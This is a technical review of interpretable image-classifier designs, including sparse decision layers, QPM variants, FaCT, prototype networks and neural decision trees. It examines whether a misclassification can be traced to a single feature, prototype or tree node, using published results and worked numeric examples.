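The annotators recognised the blamed pattern in 70.7% of cases, which would be expected whether the network had been misled by a pattern in the background or the predicted object was in the picture. Wong and colleagues acknowledged part of this problem when they noted that annotators could be expected to recognise the true class's feature every time only if the label is "actually pertinent" to the image and the features are meaningful. A recount restricted to images with a single, verified label would distinguish between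 the two explanations.

### Related measurements since 2021

Published replications of the count are hard to find, even though the code is public and the fit takes only hours. Later studies of single units have mostly measured other things.

Ju and colleagues worked with ordinary dense layers. For each mistake in a class, they list the five neurons that matter most in the adjustments that correct it. They then rank neurons by how often they appear in these lists. A high-ranking neuron is involved in many of the class's mistakes, but the ranking does not show whether it could correct any of them alone. They do not report what share of errors one neuron could correct. They advise against switching off neurons in a dense layer, because every class uses every neuron and removing one may harm other classes.

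They tried their alternative, retraining the decision layer, on the class with the lowest accuracy in a food classifier. They looked at visualisations of the 30 highest-ranked neurons and chose three that seemed unrelated to the class. Retraining raised accuracy on that class from 43.2% to 58.0%, or 37 more correct answers out of 250, while average accuracy over all classes fell from 82.7% to 82.2%. In a flower classifier, where they also chose three neurons, accuracy on the worst class rose from 33.3% to 58.3%. One neuron they examined responded to a watermark in photographs of sweet peas. These are sizeable gains from very few neurons, but they changed all three together and retrained the whole decision layer, so we cannot credit the gains to any single neuron.

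Their visualisations also show why a neuron identified as the cause of an error may be hard to interpret. One neuron in ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, responds to long diagonal lines, groups of round holes and animal faces. If it caused an error, the images that activate it most strongly would not show which of the three was responsible. Ju and colleagues therefore generate a separate picture for each class that depends on the neuron. This narrows the options, but a person must still decide which one applies.

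Other researchers have reduced errors in ordinary networks by switching off parts of them. *Where do Models go Wrong?* (2021) ranks a network's parameters, such as weights, by how strongly they are implicated in a misclassification. Turning off the top-ranked parameters improved predictions on the misclassified images more than turning off the same number of random ones. Adjusting a few of them on a single image also corrected predictions on other images that the network had misclassified for similar reasons. In *What Do Neurons Listen To?* (2026), researchers silenced 26 neurons that an audio network used for both classical music and jazz, and the network became better at recognising country and pop. They took this to suggest that the network had made some of its earlier mistakes by relying too heavily on these neurons. Because they silenced all 26 at once, the experiment doesn't show whether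 silencing any single one would have helped.

*SPADE* (Soltani Moakhar et al., 2024) also achieves sparsity, but without replacing the decision layer. It prunes a trained network separately for each input, keeping only the connections that matter most for that input, and then interprets the pruned copy. The original network still makes the prediction, so accuracy is not lost. But an ablation in the pruned copy shows only how that copy behaves, and anyone who wants to attribute the original error to a unit would have to repeat the ablation in the full network. With a sparse decision layer there is no second network to check, and later designs have reduced the number of features per class from about 39 to five.

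## Can a classifier be built so that a handful of features carries each decision?

Limiting a decision layer to five features per class lowers accuracy a lot if the features themselves stay unchanged. In *QPM*, Norrenbrock, Kaiser and colleagues (2025) tried this on ImageNet with Wong and colleagues' solver, and the accuracy of a standard ResNet-50 fell from 76.1% to 58.0%. Their Quadratic Programming Enhanced Model (QPM) also uses five features per class, but they retrained the network around those features and accuracy reached 74.2%.

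### Building a QPM

The researchers started with an ordinary network whose decision layer connects all 2,048 features to every class. During training, they added a feature diversity loss, which rewards the network when the features behind its answer peak in different places in the image. Without it, several features might respond to a bird's head while none responds to its wings. For ImageNet, they skipped this training to save computing time and began with a published network.

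A solver then picks 50 of the 2,048 features and decides which classes use which. Let $s_d$ be 1 if feature *d* is kept and 0 if not, and let $w_{c,d}$ be 1 if class *c* uses it. The solver looks for the values that maximise

$$\sum_{c,d} A_{c,d}\,w_{c,d}\,s_d \;-\; \sum_{d,d'} R_{d,d'}\,s_d\,s_{d'} \;+\; \sum_d b_d\,s_d$$

Here $A_{c,d}$ is the correlation, over the training images, between feature $d$'s activation and membership of class $c$. $R_{d,d'}$ is large when features $d$ and $d'$ are related to the classes in nearly the same way, so the second sum discourages duplicates. The last term favours features that are active in a small area. Because the unknowns multiply each other, this is a quadratic program. Every class must get exactly five features, and no two classes may get the same five. The solver needs up to four hours for datasets of birds or cars and about eleven for ImageNet.

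Finally, the researchers freeze this table of zeros and ones and train the rest of the network for another 40 passes through the data, so that the features adapt to the classes that use them. Fifty features for 200 bird species means that each feature serves 20 species on average. Such a feature cannot simply detect one species, so training pushes it towards something that its species have in common. The finished network computes

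$$z_c = \sum_{i \in S_c} f_i$$

where $S_c$ is the set of five features that class *c* uses and $f_i$ is the activation of feature *i*.

| ResNet-50 with | Features in total | Features per class | Birds | Cars | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense layer | 2,048 | 2,048 | 86.6% | 92.1% | 76.1% |
| Sparse layer, features unchanged | 807 to 1,627 | 5 | 78.0% | 86.8% | 58.0% |
| QPM | 50 | 5 | 85.1% | 91.8% | 74.2% |
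| QPM, ten features per class | 50 | 10 | 85.7% | 92.1% | 74.5% |

The bird dataset, CUB-2011, is a standard collection of labelled photographs of 200 species, and the car dataset covers 196 models. Doubling the number of features per class adds at most 0.6 points, so five features are nearly enough for these datasets once the network has adapted to using so few. Because of this adaptation, a QPM is a new network with its own errors, so there is less reason to expect its faults in the original network than there is with Wong and colleagues' sparse layer.

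The total number of features matters as well as the number per class. With a newer set of published ResNet-50 weights, a sparse layer reaches 66% accuracy on ImageNet using only 1.1 features per class. Norrenbrock and colleagues avoided these weights because many of the features already detect a single class. Errors in such a network would be very easy to trace to one unit, but learning that the network answered "hummingbird" because its hummingbird detector was active would explain almost nothing. Having fewer features than classes prevents the network from having a separate detector for every class.

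Using few features can also make a network less dependent on misleading evidence. In a variant of the bird dataset, all training photographs of a species have backgrounds from one kind of place, while the test photographs have random backgrounds. The dense network classified 33.8% of the test photographs correctly, and the QPM 64.7%. Setting $b_d$ to favour features active near the centre of the image raised the QPM's accuracy to 68.9%. Someone who notices that a QPM relies on backgrounds can therefore adjust $b_d$ before the features are chosen, without having to find the cause of each error.

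### When two classes differ by one feature

QPM has no class constants and every weight is 0 or 1, so a feature that two classes share adds the same amount to both logits. It cancels out of the margin, which becomes

$$m = \sum_{i \in S_p \setminus S_l} f_i \;-\; \sum_{j \in S_l \setminus S_p} f_j$$

The first sum covers the features that only the predicted class uses, and the second covers those that only the true class uses. If the classes share four of their five features, one term remains in each sum and $m = f_a - f_b$. An error between these two classes then depends only on whether $f_a$ is larger than $f_b$. The four shared features only help these two classes outscore the others.

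A QPM trained on ImageNet uses five features to recognize Rottweilers and five to recognize Dobermans. The breeds share four of these, and the fifth, which differs, is on the head for both. Norrenbrock and colleagues show a photograph of a Doberman with its head out of view, which the network misclassifies as a Rottweiler. The network classifies 87% of the two breeds' images correctly, but anyone who had seen the list of features could have predicted that it might misclassify photographs like this one.

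Suppose activations are never negative. Switching off a feature that only the predicted class uses lowers that class's score and leaves the true class's score unchanged. Switching off a shared feature doesn't change the margin, and switching off one that only the true class uses makes the error worse. If two classes share *k* of their five features, there are therefore at most 5 − *k* candidates for a single-unit error. With four shared features there is one candidate, and if removing it corrects the error, no other removal could have done so. That is much stronger evidence than finding that the top-ranked unit in an ordinary layer passes the test.

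When two classes share only one feature, four compete against four. The following activations are invented, and third classes are far behind.

| Features shared | Predicted class only | True class only | Margin | Features whose removal corrects the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.3 | the 0.9 feature |
| One | 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.3 | 0.6, 0.5, 0.2, 0.1 | 1.3 | none |
| One | 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.1 | 0.8, 0.7, 0.6, 0.1 | 0.3 | any of the largest three |
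| One | 0.9, 0.2, 0.1, 0 | 0.3, 0.3, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.4 | the 0.9 feature |

One feature can still be solely responsible, as in the last row, but only if the predicted class's other features are weak. QPM's features tend to be either clearly on or clearly off, with similar activations whenever they are on, which makes it harder to blame one unit. If the predicted class leads by two active features, removing one won't correct the error. If the classes have equally many active features, the lead is small, and removing any of the predicted class's active features corrects it.

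The black and tan coonhound falls between these extremes. The same network recognises it by five features: the Rottweiler's head feature, the Doberman's head feature, a neck feature, and two of the four features that the other two breeds share. The coonhound and the Doberman therefore have three features in common, and each has two that the other lacks. In a photograph that shows little more than a Doberman's head, the two body features that would favour "Doberman" have nothing to respond to, which can lead the network to misclassify the dog as a coonhound. The two features that the coonhound doesn't share with the Doberman may also contribute to this error.

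### Is there really no bias?

The argument so far assumed that an absent feature has an activation of zero, which is not true of QPM. Before the final round of training, the researchers normalise each feature, as Wong and Santurkar's code does, with a fixed mean $\mu_i$ and standard deviation $\sigma_i$. If $a_i$ is the activation before this step, the logit is

$$z_c = \sum_{i \in S_c} \frac{a_i}{\sigma_i} \;-\; \sum_{i \in S_c} \frac{\mu_i}{\sigma_i}$$

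The second sum is the same for every image but differs between classes. So although QPM has no biases on the normalised scale, each class has a constant on the original scale, determined by the features it uses. The constants of shared features still cancel.

This changes what an ablation would show for the headless Doberman. If the normalised activation is −0.2 for the Rottweiler's head feature and −0.3 for the Doberman's, "Rottweiler" leads by 0.1. Setting the Rottweiler feature to zero raises it and widens the lead to 0.3. Setting the Doberman feature to zero also raises it, which corrects the error. In this example, the ablation corrects the error by supplying missing evidence, as may have happened in some of Wong and colleagues' corrections.

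If both head features were completely inactive, the constants alone would determine the result, and every dog of either breed whose head isn't visible would get the same label. But Norrenbrock and colleagues show errors in both directions, so faint leftover activations must determine at least some of these classifications. The head features are the right ones to examine, but it would be misleading to say that the network detected a Rottweiler's head.

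The network classifies one photograph labelled "Rottweiler" as a Greater Swiss Mountain Dog. The features for the Swiss breed appear where they should on the dog's body, while most of the Rottweiler features are barely active, so the researchers suspect that the label is wrong. A person can make this check quickly because there are only five features to look at. This is a practical advantage of the design, since many ImageNet errors are probably labelling mistakes.

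### More pairs that differ by one feature

Few pairs of classes in an ordinary QPM share four features. *CHiQPM* (Norrenbrock, Kaiser and colleagues, 2025) reports a rate of 0.13% for the bird dataset, or about 26 of the 19,900 possible pairs of species. Assigning each species five of the 50 features at random would produce about two such pairs, so the solver does give similar species similar sets of features, but most species don't share four features with any other.

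CHiQPM (Calibrated Hierarchical QPM) makes these pairs more common by adding a rule to the quadratic program. The researchers list the pairs of classes whose correlations with the features are most alike and require the solution to contain at least as many four-feature pairs as the list has entries. In their standard setting, the list has half as many entries as there are classes, so the solution must contain at least 100 such pairs for the birds and 500 for ImageNet. Accuracy is 85.3% on birds, 91.9% on cars and 75.3% on ImageNet, slightly above QPM on all three.

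This makes single-unit errors possible in more cases, but we don't know how many errors it affects. Networks confuse similar classes most often, so these pairs probably make up a far larger share of errors than of all class pairs. The main results for QPM and CHiQPM cover accuracy and properties of the features, but not the share of errors between such pairs or the number of errors that one removal corrects. Either number would be easy to compute from a trained model.

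Forcing classes together also creates a problem for the feature that separates them, because almost all the training pressure to tell the two classes apart falls on it. In an example with activations typical of the bird dataset, Norrenbrock and colleagues found that the training signal on this feature was roughly 4,000 times as strong as on the shared features. A feature that starts out detecting a red eye is then pushed to respond to anything else typical of the red-eyed species. It would gradually become a species detector, and a claim that it had detected a red eye would be wrong even though its effect on the logits was exactly as calculated.

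To fix this, they add another training term, the feature grounding loss, which encourages all five features of the correct class to be active and all other features to be inactive. It reduced the share of nonzero features per image from 39.9% to 22.3%, or from about 20 of the 50 to about 11, without changing accuracy. The features also matched human annotations of the birds' attributes more closely.

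CHiQPM also sets negative activations to zero after the normalisation, so a feature's absence can no longer count against a class. The simple argument about removals then holds unless neither of the two distinguishing features is active, in which case the classes tie and there is no distinguishing feature to switch off. This nearly happened with a photograph of a Bronzed Cowbird with a pale eye. The network detected clear evidence of a black bird, but the red-eye feature that distinguishes this species from the Shiny Cowbird was almost inactive.

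For such images, CHiQPM can return a set of classes instead of one. It collects the classes that share their most active features with the predicted class. For the cowbird, this produces a set of black birds that includes the correct species. CHiQPM chooses the size of the set by conformal prediction, which uses held-out images to ensure that the sets contain the true class at a chosen average rate, called the coverage. At 88% coverage on the bird dataset, the sets contain 1.22 species on average, compared with 1.16 for a standard method that ignores the features. At 95% coverage, they contain 9.05, compared with 2.41. Returning a set is sensible when evidence is missing, but sets that follow the features grow unwieldy at high coverage.

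### The same layer on a frozen network

Retraining a whole network takes a lot of compute, and Zimmermann, Norrenbrock and Rosenhahn (2026) show in *DINO-QPM* that it isn't always necessary. They keep DINOv2, a large image network trained without class labels, unchanged. DINOv2 divides an image into patches and represents each patch as a list of numbers. A small added network turns these lists into features, averages each feature over the patches, and passes the averages to the same kind of 0/1 layer.

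With 50 features and five per class, DINO-QPM reaches 88.3% accuracy on birds and 94.0% on cars. An ordinary linear layer on DINOv2's summary of the whole image reaches 87.9% and 91.7%. Reducing DINO-QPM to 40 features and four per class leaves its accuracy the same. The bird photographs in these tests are uncropped, which makes them harder to classify than the ones in the table above, and the ResNet-50 version of QPM scores 82.9% on them. Limiting each class to a handful of features therefore need not reduce accuracy, at least for tasks with one or two hundred similar classes.

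DINO-QPM's class pairs look much like those in QPM. Brewer's Blackbird and the Rusty Blackbird share four of their five features. The feature that only Brewer's Blackbird uses is most active on the beak, which birdwatchers also use to tell the two species apart. About 95% of the activation behind DINO-QPM's predictions falls on the bird or its immediate outline, compared with 83% for the ResNet-50 version.

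An active patch on the beak is weaker evidence that the beak was responsible than it seems, because DINOv2 mixes information between patches before the features are computed. Zimmermann and colleagues measured how closely the average patch description matches the network's summary of the whole image. The match was close to zero for the largest version of DINOv2 they tried, and that version was also less accurate, at 86.5%. They suggest that its patches contained too little information about the rest of the image. If the better version does well because its patches contain more of this information, a feature located on the beak may partly depend on the rest of the bird. Switching the feature off would still show whether it decided the answer, but showing that the beak was responsible would require altering the beak in the photograph.

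### One feature with several meanings

The main objection to all of these designs is that using a small number of features does not make each feature mean one thing. QPM's features can be polysemantic because, with 1,000 ImageNet classes and 50 features, each feature is used for 100 classes on average. It is hard to think of one property that matters equally to 100 kinds of object.

Training does little to prevent a feature from responding to different things in different classes. If a feature serves both gulls and sparrows but responds to something different in each, a picture of a sparrow also raises the gull logits. These are usually so far below the sparrow logits that the increase does no harm. The training loss rises noticeably only when the unwanted activation helps a class whose logit was already close to the highest.

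Norrenbrock and colleagues infer from this that a feature may have one meaning among similar classes and several across the dataset. They tested this on the red-eye feature of a QPM that separates the Bronzed Cowbird from the Shiny Cowbird. Among images of these two species, the feature's activation was higher by almost four times its mean when annotators had marked a red eye. Over all 200 species the connection was much weaker, because the feature also responded to other things. The test covered only one feature, and the researchers call the evidence anecdotal. If the pattern is general, it would help most with errors between classes that share four features, where blaming a single unit is most plausible. A person's name for the feature would be much less reliable for explaining errors between very different classes.

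*MonoQPM* (Norrenbrock, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) goes further and splits the features. The method relies on the fact that most units in these networks end with a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, so each unit is either on or off at each position in an image. If a feature responds to gulls for one reason and to sparrows for another, different earlier units should be on in the two cases.

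For each feature, the researchers take the correctly classified training images of the classes that use it. For every image, they record the fraction of positions at which each earlier unit is on. They compress each image's fractions in two stages to a single number, chosen to separate the classes as well as possible. They then fit these numbers with one bell curve, then two, then three and so on, and keep the number of curves that fits best after a penalty for each extra one. Each curve counts as a separate concept, and a class keeps only the concepts to which its images tend to belong. The method split one feature into a concept for white seabirds and another for sparrows. On average, it found 2.6 concepts per feature for the bird dataset and 4.9 for ImageNet.

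Since the compression is designed to find differences between classes, it is likely to find groups of classes whether or not the network represents them as distinct concepts. To test it on a case with a known answer, the researchers merged the bird and car datasets into one, CUBCars, and trained QPMs on all 396 classes. Birds and cars have hardly anything in common except colour, and each car model comes in many colours, so a feature used for both must have at least two meanings. Many features were used for both, and MonoQPM separated the birds from the cars in every one of them, for all three ReLU networks tested, without using information about which dataset each image came from.

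This is a convincing result for a fairly easy problem. Separating two meanings that both concern birds is harder, and the researchers have no known answer to check those splits against. They acknowledge that one split, between two groups of birds, might separate two concepts or might divide a single eye detector.

The second test measures whether splitting the features improves predictions. If a feature that responds to a sparrow no longer adds to the logits of gulls, unlikely classes should receive less probability, and prediction sets should shrink. At 88% coverage on ImageNet, MonoQPM's sets were 66% as large as QPM's when built with a method that adds up probabilities from the most likely class downwards and is very sensitive to small amounts of probability on unlikely classes. With a less sensitive method, a summary measure of set size over all coverage levels improved by only 4%, compared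 with 20% for the sensitive one. The false activations are real, but they mostly affect classes that the model would not have predicted anyway.

MonoQPM corrects no errors because of how it selects each feature's active meaning. For each feature, it finds the class with the highest logit among those that use the feature, and treats that class's concept as the one in the image. The predicted class has the highest logit overall, so it keeps all its contributions, and its lead over other classes cannot shrink. When an image is misclassified, MonoQPM therefore picks the meaning associated with the wrong class. If a QPM misclassified a bird as a car, for example, MonoQPM would report that any feature with both a bird meaning and a car meaning had detected the car concept.

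The split concepts help show what a feature can respond to. They can't show that it misfired on a particular image, because the meaning is chosen using the predicted class. Norrenbrock and colleagues suggest that a later version could choose the meaning from the pattern of earlier units instead. This would make the choice independent of the predicted class, and it might change some answers.

MonoQPM also exposes a weakness in the argument that shared features cancel. They cancel in QPM's arithmetic, but two classes may share a feature for different reasons. If a feature responds to a pattern that belongs only to the predicted class, the true class receives the same contribution by accident. Someone reading the list of shared features would conclude, perhaps wrongly, that the image has something typical of both classes.

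### Contributions that add up exactly

QPM restricts only the last layer, and the earlier layers remain hard to follow. In *FaCT*, Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues (2025) built a network in which the contributions of learned concepts add up exactly to each logit, even when the concepts come from an early layer.

An ordinary layer multiplies its input by fixed weights, adds constants and sets negative results to zero. FaCT uses B-cos layers, which have no constants. For an input *x* and a weight vector *w* of length 1, a B-cos unit computes

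$$(w \cdot x)\,\lvert\cos(w, x)\rvert^{B-1}$$

The second factor is near 1 when the input points in the same direction as the weights and shrinks as the angle between them grows. The output can also be read as a weighted sum of the inputs, with weights that depend on the input. A chain of such layers has the same form, so for any image the whole network can be written as one weighted sum.

To obtain concepts, the researchers insert a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites a layer's activations as a combination of a few items from a large dictionary. Their dictionaries have 8,192 or 16,384 concepts, of which at most 8, 16 or 32, depending on the version, are active at each position in the image. The rest of the network receives only the activations rebuilt from these concepts, so no other information can reach the answer. If $u_k$ is the activation of concept *k*, then, leaving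 out the sum over positions in the image,

$$z_c = \sum_k \tilde{w}_{c,k}(u)\,u_k$$

On ImageNet, this costs less than three percentage points of accuracy compared with the same B-cos networks without the autoencoder.

The equation looks like the one for a linear decision layer, but the weights $\tilde{w}_{c,k}(u)$ depend on all the concept activations. Removing a concept changes the weights of the remaining concepts, so the logit may not fall by the amount the removed concept contributed. This happens even in a single B-cos unit with *B* = 2 and two input concepts with activations of 3 and 4.

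| Weights | Output | Contribution of the first concept | Output without it | Actual change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 and 0.8 | 5.00 | 1.80 | 2.56 | −2.44 |
| 0 and 1 | 3.20 | 0 | 4.00 | +0.80 |

In the first row, the concept mattered more than its contribution indicates. In the second, it contributed nothing, but removing it raises the output because the input then points in the same direction as the weights. Comparing a unit's contribution difference with the margin, which works for a linear layer, therefore does not work for FaCT. A researcher has to delete the concept and rerun the rest of the network.

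Parchami-Araghi and colleagues deleted concepts one after another, starting with the largest contribution, and tracked the top logit and the overall accuracy. Both fell faster than when they ranked the concepts by other common measures of importance, so large contributions are at least a good guide to which concepts matter. The experiment does not test whether deleting a single concept corrects an error.

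In one of the earlier layers, accuracy collapsed after only a few deletions. The researchers traced this to a small set of concepts that contribute to every decision. These concepts can mislead anyone looking for single causes, because deleting one changes so many answers that it is bound to correct, by chance, some errors the concept did not cause.

In their example of an error, the network classified a basketball photograph as volleyball. Four concepts, which the researchers describe as a ball, jerseys, a person in a shirt, and limbs, contributed to both classes. A fifth contributed only to "volleyball" and a sixth only to "basketball". Unlike the shared features in a QPM, the four shared concepts don't necessarily cancel out, because a concept can have a different weight for each class. The fifth concept is the obvious candidate for the cause of the error, but the example doesn't show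 what happens when that concept is deleted.

It is also unclear how much the fifth concept explains. The researchers used an automatic tool to name the six concepts, and it called the fifth "volleyball" and the sixth "basketball". If these names are accurate, the network preferred "volleyball" partly because an earlier layer had already detected volleyball. Finding the source of the error would require identifying what in the photograph activated that concept. FaCT can help, since it also divides a concept's activation exactly among the image's pixels.

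### Restricting more than the last layer

Other designs change which units can affect the answer directly. NeuroView (Barberan, Balestriero and Baraniuk, 2021) rounds the outputs of all units in the network to a few levels and feeds them into one linear classifier. A unit in an early layer then has its own weight for each class, which a person can read like the weights of an ordinary decision layer. But early units also feed the later ones, so subtracting an early unit's contribution from a class score gives the exact effect of removing it only if the later units are held at their original values.

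OpenAI researchers took the opposite approach in 2025 with weight-sparse transformers, small language models trained so that most weights throughout the network are zero and each unit connects to only a few others. For simple tasks, such as choosing the quotation mark that closes text in a computer program, they could isolate a small group of units and follow the calculation from input to output. A person can therefore trace what made a unit active, which QPM leaves open, as well as how the unit affected the answer. The models are less capable than ordinary ones of the same size, and the researchers isolated the units needed to get a task right, so the work does not explain what causes errors.

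## What changes when one prototype or one tree node decides the class?

Sparse layers, QPM and FaCT all add up evidence, so several small contributions can together produce a wrong answer. In other designs, one unit decides the class. A classifier can copy the class of the closest stored example, or it can send the image down a decision tree, where each branch it takes rules out some classes. We can then trace an error to a specific example or branch, but we still have to explain why that example was the closest or why the image took that branch.

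### Ten prototypes per class

The best-known prototype network, ProtoPNet, instead adds up evidence much as an ordinary decision layer does. In *This Looks Like That*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2018) trained it on the 200 bird species in the CUB-2011 dataset. The network's early layers divide a photograph into a 7 × 7 grid and describe each patch with a list of numbers. A prototype is a list of the same length, and each species has ten prototypes. During training, the researchers replaced each prototype with the list for the most similar patch from a photograph of its species, so people can look at the patch that each prototype came from.

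If $d_j$ is the distance between prototype *j* and the closest patch in a new image, the prototype's similarity $s_j$ and the logit of class *c* are

$$s_j = \log\frac{d_j^2 + 1}{d_j^2 + \epsilon}, \qquad z_c = \sum_j w_{c,j}\,s_j$$

where $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that keeps the similarity finite. Each weight starts at 1 if the prototype belongs to class *c* and at −0.5 if it doesn't, and a later stage of training pushes the negative weights towards zero. In one photograph of a red-bellied woodpecker, the network found a similarity of 6.499 to a prototype of that species' head and 4.392 to one of its wing. Both went into the species' score along with the other eight.

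An error can therefore be the joint effect of several prototypes, with no single one to blame. Suppose all the negative weights are zero, the others are 1, and only two species are in contention. If the wrong species' ten prototypes each have a similarity of 1.5 and the right species' ten each have 1.3, the margin is 2.0, and removing any one of the wrong species' prototypes still leaves it ahead by 0.5. If the right species' similarities were 1.4 instead, the margin would be 1.0, and removing any one of the wrong species' ten prototypes would correct the error, because its total would fall to 13.5 against 14.

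One prototype can still dominate, because the logarithm gives near-perfect matches much higher similarity scores. Ignoring $\epsilon$, a squared distance of 1 gives a similarity of 0.69 and a squared distance of 0.01 gives 4.62, so one very close match outweighs six moderate ones. Chen and colleagues found that ProtoPNet was at most 3.5 points less accurate than ordinary networks, but they did not measure how many of its errors depend on a single prototype.

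### When the closest prototype wins

A nearest-prototype classifier has no sum. It gives an image the class of whichever prototype is closest, and the rest have no effect. Let $d_{\text{own}}$ be the distance to the nearest prototype of the true class and $d_{\text{other}}$ the distance to the nearest prototype of any other class. The classifier is wrong exactly when

$$d_{\text{other}} < d_{\text{own}}$$

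This can happen because a wrong prototype is too close or because the right one is too far away. Chen and colleagues train against both problems, although ProtoPNet adds up similarities instead of letting one prototype decide. Their training objective includes a cluster cost, the average of $d_{\text{own}}^2$ over the training images, which training reduces, and a separation cost, which falls as $d_{\text{other}}^2$ grows.

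When a classifier makes an error, the distances to the nearest prototypes of the correct and predicted classes do not by themselves show whether the correct prototype was too far away or the wrong one too close. Suppose a photograph of a gull is 0.9 from the nearest gull prototype and 0.8 from the nearest tern prototype, so the classifier answers "tern". If gull photographs are usually 0.4 from the nearest gull prototype and 0.8 from the nearest tern prototype, the tern distance is normal and the gull prototype is too far away, perhaps because the bird is young and every gull prototype shows an adult. If the usual distances are 0.9 and 1.5, the gull distance is normal and the tern prototype is too close.

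Removing the tern prototype corrects the error in both cases if a gull prototype is the next closest. In the first case, however, adding a prototype of a young gull would be a better repair, since removing the tern prototype could cause errors on terns. If a second tern prototype lies at 0.85, it becomes the closest after the removal, and the answer stays the same. The result of an ablation in a nearest-prototype classifier thus depends heavily on whether the closest prototype has a near-duplicate.

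### The first wrong turn in a decision tree

A hard decision tree sends an image along one branch at each node and never goes back. In the Neural Prototype Tree, or ProtoTree, each node holds one prototype. *Neural Prototype Trees for Interpretable Fine-grained Image Recognition* (Nauta, van Bree and Seifert, 2020) defines the prototype's similarity to the image as $e^{-d}$, where *d* is the distance to the closest patch. In the simplest hard version, the image goes right if the similarity is above 0.5 (a distance below about 0.69) and left otherwise. One tree reaches "Scarlet Tanager" after finding a red chest and a black wing but no black stripe near the eye. A tree for 200 bird species has about 202 prototypes, but a single image's path includes 8.3 of them on average and never more than nine.

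Nauta and colleagues write that after a misclassification "the responsible node can be easily identified" by following these decisions. This is largely right for a hard tree. If the true species has one leaf, or endpoint, the image's path and the path to that leaf both start at the root and separate at some node, after which the image cannot reach the correct leaf. Assuming one leaf is reasonable here because a tree with 202 two-way nodes has 203 leaves.

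But reversing the first wrong turn corrects the error only if every later node on the right route would also choose correctly. The image never reached those nodes, so checking this requires running them on it. A rough calculation suggests that they would usually choose correctly. If a tree makes eight decisions per image, classifies 82% of images correctly, and errs independently and equally often at each node, each decision is wrong about 2.5% of the time. Around nine in ten misclassifications would then involve exactly one wrong node. In practice, wrong turns probably occur together more often, since a hidden head would affect every node that looks for part of a head. Nobody seems to have published the actual share of misclassifications with exactly one wrong node, though it would be easy to count.

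In a tree, errors caused by missing evidence can also be traced to a specific node. One ProtoTree separates the Gray Catbird from the Black Tern by checking for a green leaf, because the terns in the training photographs usually have sky or water around them. A catbird photographed against the sky would probably go down the wrong branch at that node. Setting the leaf prototype's similarity to zero would change nothing, so the natural test is to switch the image to the other branch. This is a fairer test than raising an inactive unit in a linear layer, because the node has only two branches.

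Nauta and colleagues observe that prototypes near the root of the tree are sometimes less clear than those near the leaves, probably because a single image patch has to split a large set of species in two. An error at a node near the root can therefore be hard to interpret even when it is easy to locate.

In a Neural-Backed Decision Tree (NBDT), the node's decision is itself a sum. Wan, Dunlap and colleagues (2020), in *NBDT*, build the tree from the last layer of a trained network. Each class is a leaf with its own list of weights, and a clustering method repeatedly pairs the classes or groups whose weights are most alike. A node's weights are the averages of the weights of all the classes below it. The choice between branches *L* and *R* depends on the sign of

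$$\sum_i (n_{L,i} - n_{R,i})\,a_i$$

where $n_{L,i}$ and $n_{R,i}$ are the branches' weights for unit *i* and $a_i$ is the unit's activation. This has the same form as the margin between two classes, and every unit that feeds the layer can contribute to it. The tree narrows the search from the whole classification to one two-way choice, but many weak contributions may have produced that choice.

The nodes' names are also approximate. Wan and colleagues name each node with the most specific term in WordNet, a hierarchy of nouns, that covers all the classes below it. Some groups share a property that WordNet has no noun for, such as being cylindrical. To test the names, the researchers ran a tree on images from classes it had not been trained on. Its "animal or vehicle" node sent 74.8% of them to the correct side, compared with about half for guessing. If this node sends an image to the wrong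 side, saying that the network mistook an animal for a vehicle may be misleading.

### Errors without a wrong turn

Hard trees tend to be less accurate, so Wan and colleagues use a soft tree. It calculates a probability for each branch, multiplies the probabilities along the path to each leaf, and picks the leaf with the highest product. *A Survey of Neural Trees* (2022) points out that explaining a soft tree's prediction requires the whole tree, while explaining a hard tree's prediction requires only the nodes on one path.

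In an example with invented logits, the root chooses between animals and vehicles, and the class constants are zero. Because a node's weights are averages, its score is the average of the logits below it, which is 3.0 for animals and 3.2 for vehicles.

| | Cat | Dog | Car | Lorry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit | 6.0 | 0.0 | 3.3 | 3.1 |
| Probability of the branch at the root | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
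| Probability of the class within the branch | 0.998 | 0.002 | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| Product | 0.449 | 0.001 | 0.302 | 0.248 |

A hard tree follows the vehicle branch and predicts "car". A soft tree predicts "cat", because the near-certain choice between cat and dog outweighs the doubtful choice at the root. If the photograph shows a cat, the soft tree has corrected a mistake that a hard tree could not. Wan and colleagues give this as the main advantage of soft trees.

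If the photograph shows a car, however, the soft tree is wrong even though both nodes on the route to "car" favoured the correct branch, so the error cannot be traced to a first wrong turn. It comes from comparing whole routes and depends partly on a node that a hard tree would never have reached.

ProtoTree is soft during training, and Nauta and colleagues tried two ways of making it hard afterwards. Following the likelier branch at each node matched the soft tree's prediction on 98.7% of the bird images. Choosing the leaf with the highest product of branch probabilities matched it on 99.9%. The second method displays a single path but selects it by comparing all of them, so it can make an error even if no node on the path favors the wrong branch. The first method is therefore better for tracing errors, and its accuracy is only slightly lower than the soft tree's (82.07% compared with 82.20%).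 Averaging five trees raises accuracy to 87.2%, but it combines their predictions, so an error may again have several causes.

Some evidence suggests that decision paths help people notice errors. Wan and colleagues showed people three images, one of them misclassified, and asked which one it was. When people saw the path through an NBDT without its last step, 237 of 600 answers were correct. When they saw saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that influenced an ordinary network, 87 were correct. Guessing would give about 200 correct answers, so the paths were only slightly better than chance, although the researchers describe the result as nearly a threefold improvement over saliency maps. Leaving out the last step made the task harder, since about 37% of the tree's errors occur at the final choice between two classes.

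### What happens after a bad prototype is removed?

The simplest way to remove a prototype is to set its weights to zero. In *But that's not why*, Gerstenberger, Wiegand and colleagues (2022) found that on average 206 of a ProtoPNet's 2,000 bird prototypes showed only background. Removing them lowered accuracy from 77.8% to 77.0%, and retraining the last layer raised it to 77.6%. The small net loss suggests that the remaining prototypes duplicate most of the evidence from the removed tenth.

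The researchers also tried moving the background prototypes instead of deleting them, by adding a training term that pushes prototypes away from rejected patches. After the first round, between 38 and 77 prototypes showed background again, though none showed the same patch as before. The training data still contained backgrounds that helped predict the species, so the network learned new ones. It took five rounds to eliminate all the background prototypes.

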